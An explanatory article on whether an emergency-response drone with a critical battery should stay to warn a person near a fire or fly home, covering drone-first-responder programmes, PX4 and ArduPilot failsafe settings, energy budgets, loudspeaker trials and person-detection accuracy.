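# Autonomous drones in emergency response: when to warn people and when to fly home

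## Why would an emergency drone have to choose between warning people and flying home?

Fire and rescue services use drones (uncrewed aircraft and the software that controls them) to find fires, search for missing people and send live video to crews on the road. Some also carry a loudspeaker that lets an operator broadcast messages to people below. A drone whose battery runs out in flight comes down on whatever is underneath, so manufacturers build in return-to-home, an automatic flight back to the launch point or dock. Return-to-home is one of several failsafes, which are actions the flight software takes by itself when it detects a fault or a limit, such as a lost radio link or a low battery.

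Suppose a drone is flying over a burning warehouse a few minutes before the first fire engine arrives. Its battery reaches the critical level, the charge at which the software has to act, just as its camera shows a person close to the fire. If the drone leaves at once, it will get back to its dock, but the person will hear no warning. Staying to sound an alarm may get the person to move away in time, but the drone may then not make it home. A siren a few metres from someone's head can also hurt their ears or startle them into a dangerous step.

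Either the drone's software follows an order of priority that someone set beforehand, or a person decides while the battery drains, so the drone "chooses" only in a loose sense.

### What emergency drones do at the end of 2026

In the United States, police and fire departments increasingly run drone-as-first-responder programmes. A dispatcher or pilot immediately sends a drone to an emergency call, often from a rooftop dock, usually with the aim of getting it there before the crews.

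Gatlinburg, a Tennessee town of steep roads and isolated cabins, started such a programme in September 2026. According to WIVK's *Gatlinburg Deploys Emergency Response Drones to Reach Scenes Before First Responders* (2026), its police and fire departments had flown about 120 missions with three Skydio drones by early November. The drones often arrived in under a minute and beat the crews to about 70% of calls. On October 29 firefighters set out for a reported brush fire, but the drone found a burning building on a different road. At a downtown hotel, an infrared camera showed that the fire was in the roof. Officials estimate that the drones save 20 to 30 minutes in some situations, probably at the most remote cabins. The lead is shorter in town, where the police chief said some drones take roughly 20 seconds and an officer in a car takes a little over a minute.

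Other cities followed within weeks. Sterling Heights, Michigan, can launch drones from three docking stations in as little as 20 seconds, and its firefighters can view the scene before committing equipment (FireRescue1, 2026, *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views*). Tucson began a one-year pilot covering fires, serious crashes and swift-water rescues, with drones expected to arrive in two to three minutes (Cree, 2026, *Tucson launches drone response program for some 911 calls*). Phoenix was launching a joint police and fire programme on December 2 (O'Kelley, 2026, *Phoenix police and fire departments launch drone-first-responder program to arrive at scenes*).

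The best guide to how many agencies use these drones is the number allowed to fly them out of the pilot's sight, which in the US requires a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the national aviation regulator. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that is critical of police drones, obtained a list showing that over 1,000 public safety agencies had received a waiver by February 2026 under a faster process that began in April 2025. The FAA had granted 976 in the seven years before that. Some of the agencies with waivers have yet to launch a drone programme. Emergencies like a burning warehouse are also not typical of the work. EFF points to an analysis of flights in Chula Vista, California, where the drones often went to low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health or loud music. A pilot could fly for months without seeing a person beside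 a fire when the drone's battery is nearly empty, which is a reason to decide in advance what the drone should do.

Most of the routine flying is automatic. The Gatlinburg programme's manager, a firefighter and paramedic, told WIVK that staff "just hit a button" and the drone takes off, flies to the address and points its camera at it. Skydio's software also plans the route around terrain and buildings, flies the drone back and lands it.

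By late 2026, some towns routinely used drones that fly themselves to a fire, but drones that deal with the fire on their own were still prototypes. Acar and Baydemir (2026), in *State-of-the-art electronic systems and decision-making architectures...*, reviewed the research on wildfire robots and found that sensors and image recognition are already in substantial operational use, while autonomous intervention and coordination among several machines remain mostly research. An $11 million contest with a track for autonomous wildfire response ended in September 2026 without a grand prize winner (XPRIZE, 2026). *How to win an XPRIZE* (Mouallem) recounts how the defence company Anduril used a fleet of autonomous aircraft and failed to detect the first two of its three test fires in Alaska, though it still won $2.2 million. *Award for Bristol drones that target wildfires with autonomous response*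 (Attwood, 2026) reports a $500,000 award for a drone swarm from the University of Bristol.

### In the loop and on the loop

An automatic drone with a *human in the loop* must wait for a person's decision before it acts. In Gatlinburg, for example, the drone does not launch until someone presses the button.

With a *human on the loop*, the drone acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. Multi-drone flying is the clearest example. In September 2025 the Las Vegas police became the first US agency allowed to have one remote pilot, the person responsible for the flight, who may be far from the scene, oversee several drones, according to Skydio's announcement, *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* (Player and Stoltz). By March 2026 another twelve public safety agencies had approval for up to four drones per pilot, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026). The pilot sees every drone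 on one map with its live video. When a drone runs low on battery or loses its radio link, it starts back on its own. The pilot can take manual control of any drone with a click, or order all of them to pause, descend or return.

One flight can therefore use both arrangements, with a person in the loop at take-off and on the loop for the trip home. The alarm over the warehouse could fall under either. If it needs a person's approval, a pilot with four video feeds has to notice the figure near the fire, understand what the battery reading means and answer in time. If it doesn't, the software needs a rule for this case, so whoever wrote the rules must have anticipated it.

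Acar and Baydemir favour "supervised autonomy" for wildfire work. People set the mission's purpose, give approvals, can override the machine and remain accountable for high-consequence choices, while the machine handles perception, navigation and fallback behaviour within set bounds. This division is sensible on paper, but the warehouse case blurs it. Flying home on a low battery looks like fallback behaviour, but it also looks like a high-consequence choice because it means leaving a person beside a fire.

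### The York firefighter drone

Researchers have studied this problem in most detail using a drone that exists only as a model. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), from the computer science department and law school at the University of York, use it in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* as the running example for a method of writing and checking rules. The Gran Sasso Science Institute in Italy and its partners later worked on the same drone.

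The imagined drone has three tasks at a warehouse. First, it uses a thermal camera to look for a possible fire. Second, it uses a depth camera, which measures distance, to locate the fire and reports the position to a human teleoperator, who works with the drone remotely. Third, it sprays water to contain the fire until the fire brigade arrives. The drone also has a loudspeaker for sounding an alarm, vision software that checks whether a person is nearby, and motors and navigation software that can return it to a home location.

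An emergency drone has firefighters, bystanders and its teleoperators around it, and each group raises a different concern. Video of the building may include bystanders who never agreed to be filmed, which raises legal and ethical questions of privacy. A loud alarm close to anyone is a social problem, and Getir Yaman and colleagues note that the person near the drone is likely to be a firefighter at work. The teleoperators may be standing in the home area, where they would not want a drone sounding its siren.

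The alarm in this example has three uses. Getir Yaman and colleagues first describe it as a low-battery signal. Elsewhere it tells a person that the camera is recording. In a rule from the outside experts they recruited, it sounds when someone is near and the temperature is dangerously high, with the stated purpose of preventing harm. The model uses a single event, *SoundAlarm*, for all three, so someone on the ground who heard the siren could not tell whether it meant "you are on camera" or "get out". Only the heat warning matters in the warehouse scene, and a real drone would do better with a spoken message.

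*Firefighting UAV*, a case-study page from York's RoboStar, describes a simulation of the same kind of drone. The simulated world is a space 50 metres by 60 with one box-shaped building between 6 and 20 metres high. There is no rain, and the wind stays below 8 metres per second. The fires are 36 millimetres wide and 60 high, about the size of a matchbox, and the drone detects one only from half a metre away or less. It flies at 1 metre per second and lands in a home area one metre square. People appear only in the rules, not in this description of the world.

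The simulated battery becomes critical 20 minutes after take-off or 3 minutes after the drone has sprayed water, wherever the drone is. At 1 metre per second, the longest straight flight home, from above the roof of the tallest building at the far corner, takes about 80 seconds. But the simulation determines when the battery is critical by time alone and does not track the remaining charge, so it cannot show whether the drone could spare half a minute for a warning. The York team built it to show the order of events and whether that order breaks a rule.

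### Three demands that collide

The drone first needs to keep enough charge to fly home. If it falls, it can injure someone, quite possibly the person it stayed to warn. Returning also lets it carry on working later, which is why the drone in the York example goes home when its battery is critical. Once recharged, a drone can search the other side of the building, which it couldn't do if it had crashed. Near a fire, heat can also damage the drone's electronics, so Acar and Baydemir argue that its decision-making should include its distance from the fire and the time it spends close to it.

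The competing demand is to warn people in danger, and it is strongest when no one else is there to do it. Once firefighters reach the warehouse, they can shout warnings and go in. Before then, the drone's loudspeaker may be the only way to warn people, and a drone-as-first-responder programme exists to get the drone there in those minutes. The better the programme works, the more often the drone will be alone with whoever is below. Getir Yaman and colleagues also make this case at one point, writing that where there is a risk of fire, one can imagine that the drone should continue its mission even if that exhausts the battery.

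The third demand, not to startle or deafen people nearby, limits how the drone can warn them. An alarm has to be loud enough to be heard over the fire and the drone's own rotors, but flying closer makes it more harmful as well as easier to hear. Moving back to a safer distance takes time, and the drone uses charge in the air whether or not the siren is on. If the drone flies straight home with the alarm sounding, it brings the noise to the teleoperators.

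A second drone can partly solve the problem. DroneXL describes how a pilot with multi-drone approval can send a relief aircraft to a long call, so that the first can fly home while the pilot keeps watching the scene through the second. If the relief drone also carries a loudspeaker, it can continue warning the people below. This only works if a relief drone is available and someone sends it early enough. Charlton, in *Multi-Drone Operations*, written for Skydio, concedes that most programmes have assigned one drone and one remote pilot to each call. DroneXL counted 14 organisations with multi-drone waivers in March 2026, including an electricity utility, compared with more than 1,100 public safety bodies with permission to fly a drone out of sight.

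The scene also assumes that the drone's information is right. In the York model, "person nearby" is either true or false, but a camera over a real fire gives less certain information. Acar and Baydemir found that thermal imaging generally works better through smoke than an ordinary camera, but a hot surface can look like a fire, and a warm object stops standing out when its background reaches the same temperature. A drone might use its last spare charge to warn a heated oil drum it had mistaken for a person, or fly home without detecting someone nearby.

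A remote pilot looking at the same picture would often do better, but only if the picture gets through. Acar and Baydemir warn that in large fires, mobile phone links, local radio gateways and satellite positioning may all degrade at once. A drone that loses its link over the warehouse can't wait for an answer from its pilot, so it has to act on what a person decided before take-off.

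## What does a drone do now when its battery runs low?

As the battery drains, most drones first warn the pilot, then fly home, and finally land wherever they are. The software chooses each step by comparing its estimate of the remaining charge with thresholds that the manufacturer or operator set before the flight. The public documentation for PX4 and ArduPilot, two open-source autopilots (the programs that fly a drone), describes this process and gives many of the default values. DJI and Skydio drones, which rescue teams often fly, work similarly.

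### Estimating the charge

A drone cannot measure its remaining charge directly, so it estimates the charge from voltage and current. PX4's *Battery Estimation Tuning (Power Setup)* describes three methods. The default one uses only the voltage, which falls as a battery empties. PX4's *Parameter Reference* puts a full cell at 4.05 volts and an empty one at 3.6, so a reading halfway between counts as half full. But voltage also dips whenever the motors draw more current, so the battery looks emptier than it is during a hard climb and seems to recover when the drone levels off.

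Load compensation corrects for the voltage dip caused by the battery's internal resistance. The software multiplies the current by the resistance and adds the result to the measured voltage.

The most accurate method also keeps a running total of the current drawn from the battery. It still needs the starting voltage to estimate how full the battery was at take-off, because the total only covers current used since then. As the battery empties, the software gives the voltage more weight again, in case someone entered the wrong capacity. PX4 recommends entering about 90% of the capacity printed on the label, because too high a figure can make the estimate drop suddenly in flight.

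Cold and wear generally raise a battery's internal resistance. PX4's typical figure is 5 milliohms per cell, which lowers each cell's voltage by 0.075 volts at 15 amps, the average current PX4 assumes by default. If the resistance doubled on a freezing night, the voltage would drop by another 0.075 volts, a sixth of the range between full and empty. The default method would then underestimate the charge by about 17 percentage points, and the drone might fly home earlier than necessary. With load compensation, PX4 keeps re-estimating the resistance during the flight, which should remove most of this error.

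### From warning to forced landing

By default, a drone running PX4 warns at 15% charge and treats 7% as critical and 5% as an emergency. With the setting that PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* recommends, the drone returns at the critical level and lands on the spot at the emergency level. For drones with a parachute, the operator can replace the emergency landing with flight termination, which cuts the motors and can release the parachute.

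By default, though, a PX4 drone does not use the recommended setting. It only gives a warning and keeps flying until the pilot acts or the battery runs out. Manufacturers who build on an autopilot can choose a different default. The drone maker DeltaQuad, for example, makes return the default in its *Low Battery Failsafe Trigger* and advises customers not to change the settings.

A fixed percentage doesn't reflect how far away the drone is, so PX4's recommended setting also sends the drone home when its remaining flight time falls to the time it needs to get back. The software estimates the return time along the planned route, including the climb, descent and landing, then multiplies it by 1.1 and adds 100 seconds as a margin. In March 2026 this time-based return was still a separate setting that was off by default, but PX4's development documentation of December 2026 makes it part of the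 recommended battery action.

The route home may be longer than a straight line. According to PX4's *Return Mode (Generic Vehicle)*, a drone with rotors normally climbs to 60 metres, unless it is already higher or is close to its destination. It then flies to its home position or a rally point, whichever is nearer. A rally point is an alternative landing place the operator chose beforehand. Where it can, the drone flies around zones the operator has marked as closed.

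ArduPilot's trigger is cruder, but the operator can adjust it. By default, the failsafe triggers when the battery stays below 10.5 volts for more than 10 seconds. The operator can also set it to trigger when the remaining capacity drops below a chosen level, and ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe* suggests 20%. The drone then sounds a loud buzzer, flashes yellow lights, shows "Low Battery!" on the pilot's screen and carries out the action the operator chose, which ArduPilot recommends be a return. The operator can also set a second, lower threshold at which the drone lands.

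*A Review of the Operational Use of UAS in Public Safety Emergency* (Ray, Singer and Ahmed, 2022) gives the best account of the return-to-home failsafe in use on DJI drones. It covers 114 incidents to which the Boulder Emergency Squad, a rescue team in Colorado, took drones between 2016 and 2021. The drone continuously estimated its remaining flight time, allowing for its distance from the landing zone, and gave audible warnings. If the battery became critically low, the drone could take control and fly home. A lost connection or a command from the pilot also triggered return-to-home, which was the only contingency mode these drones had. Pilots often used it when nothing was wrong because it was a convenient way to get the drone back.

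Skydio's *Supported MAVLink Parameters* lists the same three levels as PX4, but prints them as 0.15%, 0.07% and 0.05%. These must be fractions with a stray percent sign, because 0.07% of a 40-minute battery would last less than two seconds. The levels are read-only over MAVLink, a common language for messages between drones and ground software. A fire department's own software could read the level at which a Skydio drone's battery counts as critical, but couldn't use MAVLink to change it.

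### What the pilot can cancel

Before most failsafe actions, a PX4 drone hovers for five seconds to give the pilot time to respond. The pilot can stop the action by switching to another flight mode from the hand controller or the ground station. Moving the control sticks has no effect during those five seconds. Afterwards, moving them normally gives control back to the pilot. An older version of the documentation, PX4's *Return Mode*, listed an exception for when the drone was handling a critical battery, and the current version lists one for whenever "the active failsafe state" prevents it. A pilot who wants to keep the drone over a person at 7% battery should therefore switch modes rather than rely on the sticks.

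A drone on a distance-aware return keeps flying home unless someone intervenes, even if its battery estimate improves on the way, for example because the wind has dropped. Flight termination is the only action that nobody can reverse in the air.

ArduPilot also lets the pilot retake control by changing the flight mode. But once the battery failsafe has fired, it won't fire again until someone restarts the autopilot, unless the operator has set up the second threshold. A pilot who cancels the return to keep a siren going may therefore leave the drone with no automatic protection against an empty battery.

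### Low battery and lost link together

If two failsafes trigger at once, PX4 takes the more severe action. Its fixed ranking, from mildest to most severe, is: ignore the fault, warn, hold position, return, land, stop the motors and terminate the flight.

Suppose the drone over the warehouse loses its link to the ground station. By default it waits 10 seconds before it treats the link as lost, and then hovers for the usual five seconds. If the operator chose "hold" for a lost link and the battery then becomes critical, the drone flies home because return outranks hold. If the operator chose "land", landing outranks return, so the drone comes down beside the fire even if it has enough charge to get back. At the emergency level, the battery failsafe lands the drone, even if the operator chose "return" for a lost link.

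This ranking makes sense over an empty field, where landing early is the cautious choice. But if the drone is over a burning building with someone next to it, landing may well be worse than flying home, and the ranking can't reflect that.

In ArduPilot, the drone's response depends on which fault comes first. The battery failsafe does nothing if the drone is already returning or landing, so a drone flying home because of a lost radio link continues. Taken literally, this rule would also stop the second battery threshold from landing a drone that is already returning. But ArduPilot's suggested settings, return at the first threshold and land at the second, only work if the landing can interrupt the return. Operators who rely on that interruption should test it with the software version they fly. On the DJI drones in Boulder, a low battery and a lost link couldn't trigger conflicting responses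 because both led to return-to-home.

### Whether people below affect the choice

None of the documented battery failsafes takes account of people below. PX4's failsafes can respond to the battery, lost links, a poor position fix, high wind, a failed motor, other aircraft and the edge of a permitted area, but not to a person on the ground. Neither PX4 nor ArduPilot has a setting that would delay a return or move a landing because someone is there. The three triggers that Ray and colleagues list for DJI's return-to-home don't involve people either. Skydio's published levels are based only on charge, though its software could also use other logic.

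DroneResponse, a research system for emergency drones at the University of Notre Dame, has vision software that recognises a person, after which the drone stops searching and follows them. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) describes the system's low-battery behaviour separately. The drone returns to its launch point when its charge drops below a threshold or the signal is lost, though the operator can set it to land at the nearest prepared pad instead. The drone can therefore detect a person and still leave at the same charge as if it had found no one, so better cameras alone would not change when it leaves.

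An operator can allow for people in advance only roughly, by putting rally points in places that are usually empty or using a closed zone to keep the route home away from a schoolyard. But these places are fixed, and if PX4 can't find a route around the closed zones, it flies straight to its destination. A forced landing brings the drone down from its current position, even if people are below.

### An energy budget for the warehouse

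How long could the drone afford to stay? Suppose a full battery lasts 40 minutes and the drone uses the same power whether it hovers or flies forward. The dock is 2 kilometres away. The drone flies at 12 metres per second through the air, but a headwind of 6 metres per second on the way home halves its speed over the ground. The operator wants it to land with 10% of its charge left. The charge it needs when the alarm starts is then:

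*charge needed = reserve + (minutes of alarm + minutes to fly home) ÷ minutes of endurance*

The flight home takes 2,000 ÷ 6 = 333 seconds, or about 5.6 minutes, which uses 14% of the charge. A five-minute alarm uses 12.5%. To keep the 10% reserve, the drone has to start the alarm with at least 36% left and leave at 24%. Each extra minute over the warehouse uses 2.5%.

This is well above the level that would trigger the automatic failsafes. PX4's distance-aware return would allow 1.1 × 333 + 100 = 467 seconds for the trip and start it at about 19% battery. ArduPilot's suggested threshold is 20%. If the pilot cancelled PX4's return at 19% to sound a full five-minute alarm, the drone would have about 7% left for a trip that needs 14%, and would run out of power about halfway home. At 19%, it could sound the alarm for about two minutes and still reach the dock, with almost no charge left. The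 decision to give a longer warning therefore has to come well before the failsafe triggers.

Without the distance-aware return, the drone would turn for home at 7% and start to land at 5%. On a 40-minute battery, that 2% lasts 48 seconds, and the drone would spend five of them hovering. It would cover about 260 metres against the wind and come down more than 1.7 kilometres from the dock. Even in still air, it would land about 1.5 kilometres short. A drone running the March 2026 version of PX4 would have behaved this way if its operator had chosen "return at critical level, land at emergency level" and left every other setting at its default.

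The result depends heavily on the conditions. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the five-minute alarm and the 10% reserve.

| Situation | Flight home | Charge for the flight home | Charge needed to start the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headwind of 6 m/s, as above | 5.6 min | 14% | 36% |
| No wind | 2.8 min | 7% | 29% |
| Tailwind of 6 m/s | 1.9 min | 5% | 27% |
| Headwind of 9 m/s | 11.1 min | 28% | 50% |
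| Cold or old battery that lasts 32 min | 5.6 min | 17% | 43% |
| Smaller drone that lasts 25 min | 5.6 min | 22% | 52% |
| Rally point 500 m away | 1.4 min | 3% | 26% |

Wind matters most, and its effect grows as it approaches the drone's airspeed. Increasing the headwind from 6 to 9 metres per second doubles the flight time home, and at 12 the drone would make no progress. In practice it could fly faster, but it would use more power, so the assumption of equal power draw would no longer hold. The trip out can also mislead the pilot, because the wind that slows the drone on the way home shortened the outbound flight to less than two minutes.

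The smaller drone in the table is similar to those rescue teams have flown. The Boulder squad's DJI Mavics lasted 25 to 30 minutes, so a drone like that might have to start a five-minute alarm with half its battery left. Ray and colleagues also describe a November 2020 mission in which the squad searched for a missing hiker near a mountain peak about 4 kilometres from the trailhead. The climb and the flights to and from the search area used so much of the battery that the drone had little time to search.

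An old battery causes a further problem if the drone's software still assumes the original capacity. Suppose the battery now lasts only 32 minutes, but the software counts down from 40 and the pilot starts the alarm at an indicated 36%. The drone has about six and a half minutes of flight left. After five minutes of alarm, it would fly for another minute and a half and come down about 1.4 kilometres from the dock. PX4 would probably correct its estimate before then, because it relies more on voltage as the battery empties, but the pilot would see a sudden drop in charge, perhaps in the middle of the alarm.

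Adding a rally point is the easiest improvement in the table. Landing at a safe place 500 metres away saves about 10% of the charge, enough to sound the alarm for another four minutes. PX4 also has a return type that sends the drone home if the battery allows it and otherwise to the closest rally point, provided that point is nearer than home. Someone has to collect the drone from the rally point, but that is a small problem compared with losing it.

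A drone that leaves its dock fully charged takes about 25 minutes to drop to 36%. In a town, a fire crew will usually have arrived by then. The conflict is more likely at remote addresses, such as Gatlinburg's outlying cabins, where the crew may still be on the road. It can also arise anywhere if the drone took off with a partly charged battery, perhaps straight after another call. By default, PX4 allows the motors to start at any charge down to the critical level of 7%. The drone in this example needs about 66% at take-off to fly out with the wind behind it, search for 10 minutes and still be able to give a five-minute alarm. An operator can raise PX4's minimum to around that level.

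### Wrong readings and wrong settings

Such a budget is useful only if the battery reading is right and the failsafe does what the operator expects. Documentation and user reports describe several ways this can go wrong, but they don't show how often drones have crashed as a result.

Sometimes the charge estimate is wrong. In *Battery State Estimation Not Working*, a thread on PX4's forum, a user reported that the indicated charge fell from over 90% to under 10% within a few seconds of full throttle. The user had tried both load compensation and current counting. The measured voltage had dropped only from 4.0 to 3.87 volts per cell, which on PX4's default scale would take the reading from 89% to 60% even without correction. A slightly larger error would have put the reading below the critical level, and a drone set to return at that level would have left the scene with a nearly full battery.

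In other cases the protection is missing without anyone noticing. PX4's distance-aware return needs an estimate of the remaining flight time. With an ordinary battery, it can't make one until someone enters the battery's capacity, which is unset by default. According to PX4's documentation, this failsafe then never triggers and gives no warning. An operator could choose the recommended action, believing that the drone will allow for distance, and have only the fixed levels of 7% and 5%.

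ArduPilot's default threshold of 10.5 volts poses a similar problem. It suits a three-cell battery, where it equals 3.5 volts per cell. On a larger drone with six cells, it equals 1.75 volts per cell, far below the 3 volts at which, according to PX4, damage to a lithium-polymer battery under load is likely. Unless the operator raises the threshold or sets a capacity limit, the drone will probably fall before the failsafe triggers.

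The numbers that stand for each action are also easy to confuse. For the low-battery action, 2 means "return" in ArduPilot and "land" in PX4. *PX4 Parameters*, a settings page for a personal drone project, sets the PX4 action to 2 and describes it as "return to launch". The page also uses 2 for a lost radio link, where it does mean return, so the mistake is understandable. With that page's critical level of 15%, a drone over the warehouse would land next to the fire instead of flying home, even though the six minutes left in its 40-minute battery would have been enough to reach the dock.

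## When is it worth staying to warn people?

An energy budget shows how many minutes a drone can spare. Whether it should use them to warn people depends on how likely it is that someone is there, whether that person would hear the message and act on it, and what happens if the drone then fails to get home. There are good measurements of whether people can hear a message, but hardly any of whether they act on it.

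### How far a drone's voice carries

In late 2025 the drone company Blue Innovation (ブルーイノベーション) ran trials for Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency to find out whether drones could replace or supplement the outdoor loudspeakers that Japanese towns use for disaster warnings. The company's report, *災害情報伝達手段としてのドローンの活用に向けた実証実験報告書* (2026), describes a test with eight listeners at a ski resort. Two drones, one with a 15-watt loudspeaker and one with a 30-watt, hovered at heights of 15 to 60 metres and played a spoken message of about 26 seconds. The listeners scored how much of it they understood, from 1 (nothing) to 5 (everything).

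The average score was 4.9 at horizontal distances of up to 400 metres. Neither height nor flying past at up to 12 metres per second made much difference. The scores include the effect of rotor noise because the drones were in the air. On average, listeners could still hear something at over 700 metres, though not necessarily the words.

Direction mattered more, because the loudspeakers were directional. The worst score, 3.6, came from a drone 400 metres away that was facing the other way. When it turned round, the score rose to 4.75. The message also sounded louder 100 metres in front of the drone than directly underneath it. A drone over the warehouse should therefore stop well short of the person and face them. They would hear it at least as well, the siren wouldn't go off next to their head, and the drone would be less likely to hit them if it fell.

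A second trial, in Tokyo, was closer to an urban emergency. The background noise was about 70 decibels, compared with about 55 at the ski resort, and the drone stood on a roof 45 metres up, so its rotors probably added no noise. Listeners up to 200 metres away rated it 4.7 on average when they had a clear line of sight. When a glass wall about a metre high blocked the line of sight, they heard nothing at any distance. Someone inside or behind the warehouse may therefore not hear a drone that people in the car park hear clearly.

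None of these trials involved a fire. In one test, the two drones measured 64 and 68 decibels at 400 metres, quieter than the background noise in Tokyo. A burning building with pumps and engines running could easily be louder still. Halving the distance adds about 6 decibels, so 100 to 200 metres is a safer planning range for a noisy scene than 400. Some of the emergency experts surveyed for *Development of the Aerial Remote Triage System using drones* also worried about noise. They agreed only moderately that a drone's loudspeaker could help injured people, partly because injured people can't answer.

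### Real warnings, and whether people obeyed

Sendai, a city on Japan's north-east coast, has the best-documented system. According to Kyodo News' *Drones take flight in Japan's disaster efforts* (2025), the city introduced it in October 2022 because municipal staff and volunteer firefighters had died in the 2011 tsunami while urging residents to flee. When a tsunami warning comes in, two drones take off automatically and fly along the shore, telling surfers and beachgoers to leave.

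They first did this in a real emergency on July 30, 2025, after the earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. City staff told Blue Innovation that the drones began broadcasting as soon as the advisory came out. The staff also found that their manual lacked some instructions, such as how to check that a command had worked. In a timing trial that November, the message started an average of 61 seconds after a simulated alert, eight seconds before the drone left its dock. A similar system in the town of Ichinomiya took 112 seconds because its drone flew to the start of its route before broadcasting.

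Sendai's drones avoid the warehouse problem because the city planned the flight around the battery. The agency's draft report, *災害情報伝達手段としてのドローンの活用に関する検討報告書（案）* (2026), lists a flight time of 15 minutes and a route of 4 kilometres each way. For a tsunami advisory, the drone plays a 21-second message as it passes, then flies home. If it stopped for five minutes to warn one person, it would use a third of its battery and probably couldn't finish the route.

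On the same day in Kamogawa, speaker drones warned surfers to get out of the water, according to Flag Chronicle's *Japan Puts Tsunami Flags to Use in Evacuation* (2025). Neither that article nor the accounts from Sendai give the number of people who left because of a drone. That number would be hard to determine, since sirens, flags and announcements gave the same warning.

Simulated evacuations don't show how people would respond to a drone in a real emergency. In a 2024 drill in Miyako, operators watched live video and steered people with instructions such as "Go right", but Kyodo News notes that the people were acting as evacuees. In Ichinomiya's exercise, staff flew a drone to a tsunami refuge, spoke to the people there through it and watched for a reaction. Exercises like these rely on people listening, understanding and wanting to cooperate. They can test the video link, the controls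 and the wording, but not how people react when they are filming the fire, waiting for a relative or wondering whose drone it is. A computer model in which every evacuee follows the drone would have the same weakness.

The Fire and Disaster Management Agency (消防庁) concluded in March 2026 that speaker drones are a useful supplement to fixed loudspeakers but can't yet replace them. In *「災害情報伝達手段としてのドローンの活用に関する検討報告書」の公表* (2026), it says they help most with tsunami warnings on the coast and forest-fire warnings in the mountains, where many people are out of range of a fixed loudspeaker and the drone's message may be the only one they get. Drones are less promising for floods that come with a typhoon, because the trial drones couldn't fly reliably in winds much above their rated limits. Ishikawa Prefecture tested drones for river flooding in 2025 but hasn't moved to full operation, mainly because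 of the cost.

### Is anyone there?

A warning only helps if someone is below to hear it, and software that looks for people from the air misses many of them in the conditions where a fire service would need it. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detection programs on colour photographs from two aerial search datasets, after degrading the photographs to imitate disaster conditions.

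| Condition | Share of people found |
|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 75–89% |
| Heavy simulated smoke | 15–41% |
| Simulated haze lit by fire | 9–41% |
| Exposure of a dim dusk | 0% |

The "heavy" smoke still lets through about a quarter of the light, so thick smoke beside a real fire would probably hide more. On 300 real night images, one of the programs found 2 of 759 people, though the unfamiliar city scenes, rather than the darkness, may explain part of that failure. Simulated sun glare on water also raised one program's false detections from 33 to 655 across 862 images.

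Vinaykumar and Kamasani stress that when the software misses a person, it usually draws no box at all rather than one in the wrong place, so the pilot sees the same thing as when nobody is there.

Thermal cameras cope better with darkness, but they aren't reliable either. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested a standard detector on thermal recordings that were new to it. It found 54.5% of the people, with 0.14 false detections per frame. At two frames a second, that would be about 17 false detections a minute, although many would be repeat detections of the same object. They also flew an ordinary colour camera over a person who stayed still in earth-coloured clothes. From 60 metres and higher, the software ranked that person among its 16 best candidates in at most 7.5% of the samples. A bright vest raised this to as much as 95% from 60 metres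 and 100% from 90. The samples were small and came from a single site, so the exact percentages mean little, but the contrast is large.

The case for staying is strongest when people can walk and don't know they are in danger. They are also somewhat easier to spot because they move. Someone who lies still may be unable to act on an alarm. An unconscious person needs a rescuer, and the drone can send their position in seconds and leave.

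How well detectors find people under trees depends on the method. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that search for whatever the operator types, using pictures taken from below the canopy. For "person", they scored 54 to 58 out of 100 on average precision, which falls with missed people and false detections. After training on forest images, they scored 55 to 68. Adding another item to the request, such as "bag" or "hat", changed the score for people with three of the four detectors.

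A 2021 system by Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber, which Venkat and Anjali describe, did much better. It combined thermal images taken along a flight path to see past the leaves, and found 38 of 42 hidden people with one false alert. But it flew at about 1 metre per second, and at that speed a drone with a 40-minute battery could cover at most 2.4 kilometres.

Seeing nobody through smoke is weak evidence that nobody is there. Suppose, for illustration, that one scene in ten has a person in danger, and that the software reports a person in 5% of the scenes where there is none. In clear air, where the software finds 85% of people, a detection raises the chance that someone is there from 10% to 65%, and an empty picture lowers it to 2%. In smoke, where it finds 35%, a detection raises the chance to only 44%, and an empty picture lowers it to 7%. Under a rule of "leave if no person is detected", the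 drone would leave as if the empty picture were proof that nobody was there.

### What a falling drone can do

A 4-kilogram drone that loses power 60 metres up has this much energy when it lands, ignoring air resistance:

*E = mass × gravity × height = 4 × 9.81 × 60 ≈ 2,350 joules*

Without air resistance, the falling drone would hit the ground after about 3.5 seconds at 34 metres per second. Air resistance would slow it by an amount that depends on its shape and how it tumbles. With a drag area of 0.1 square metres, which is plausible for a drone this size, it would land at about 23 metres per second with 1,100 joules of kinetic energy.

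Two of the FAA's categories for flight over people set an injury limit. In the stricter one, a hit must injure a person less than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds of energy, or about 15 joules. In the other, the limit is 25 foot-pounds, or 34 joules. The falling drone's energy is about 160 times the first limit and 70 times the second, or 73 and 32 times after allowing for drag. These ratios overstate the injury somewhat, because a drone can bend, break or glance off and transfer only part of its energy, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. A 4-kilogram drone reaches 34 joules after falling 86 centimetres.

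The energy of a drone's fall depends as much on its weight as on the height it falls from. Sendai's drones weigh 9.8 kilograms with their equipment, so one falling from 30 metres would release about 2,900 joules, more than the lighter drone would from twice the height.

A controlled landing is far less dangerous. At 1 metre per second, the same 4-kilogram drone has 2 joules of kinetic energy, although its rotors can still cut someone. With a parachute, it would have to descend at no more than about 4 metres per second to stay under 34 joules. The worst outcome of staying too long is therefore that the battery runs out in the air. If the software starts a forced landing in time, the more likely loss is the drone itself.

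A crash can also start a fire, because a crushed lithium battery may burn. The risk is lower when the battery is almost empty, which is one reason air-cargo rules limit lithium-ion batteries shipped on their own to 30% charge. A drone that crashes after staying too long therefore has less energy left to feed a fire than one that crashes on the way out. A battery fire adds little danger next to a warehouse that is already burning, but it could be the most serious consequence of a crash in dry grass on a windy day.

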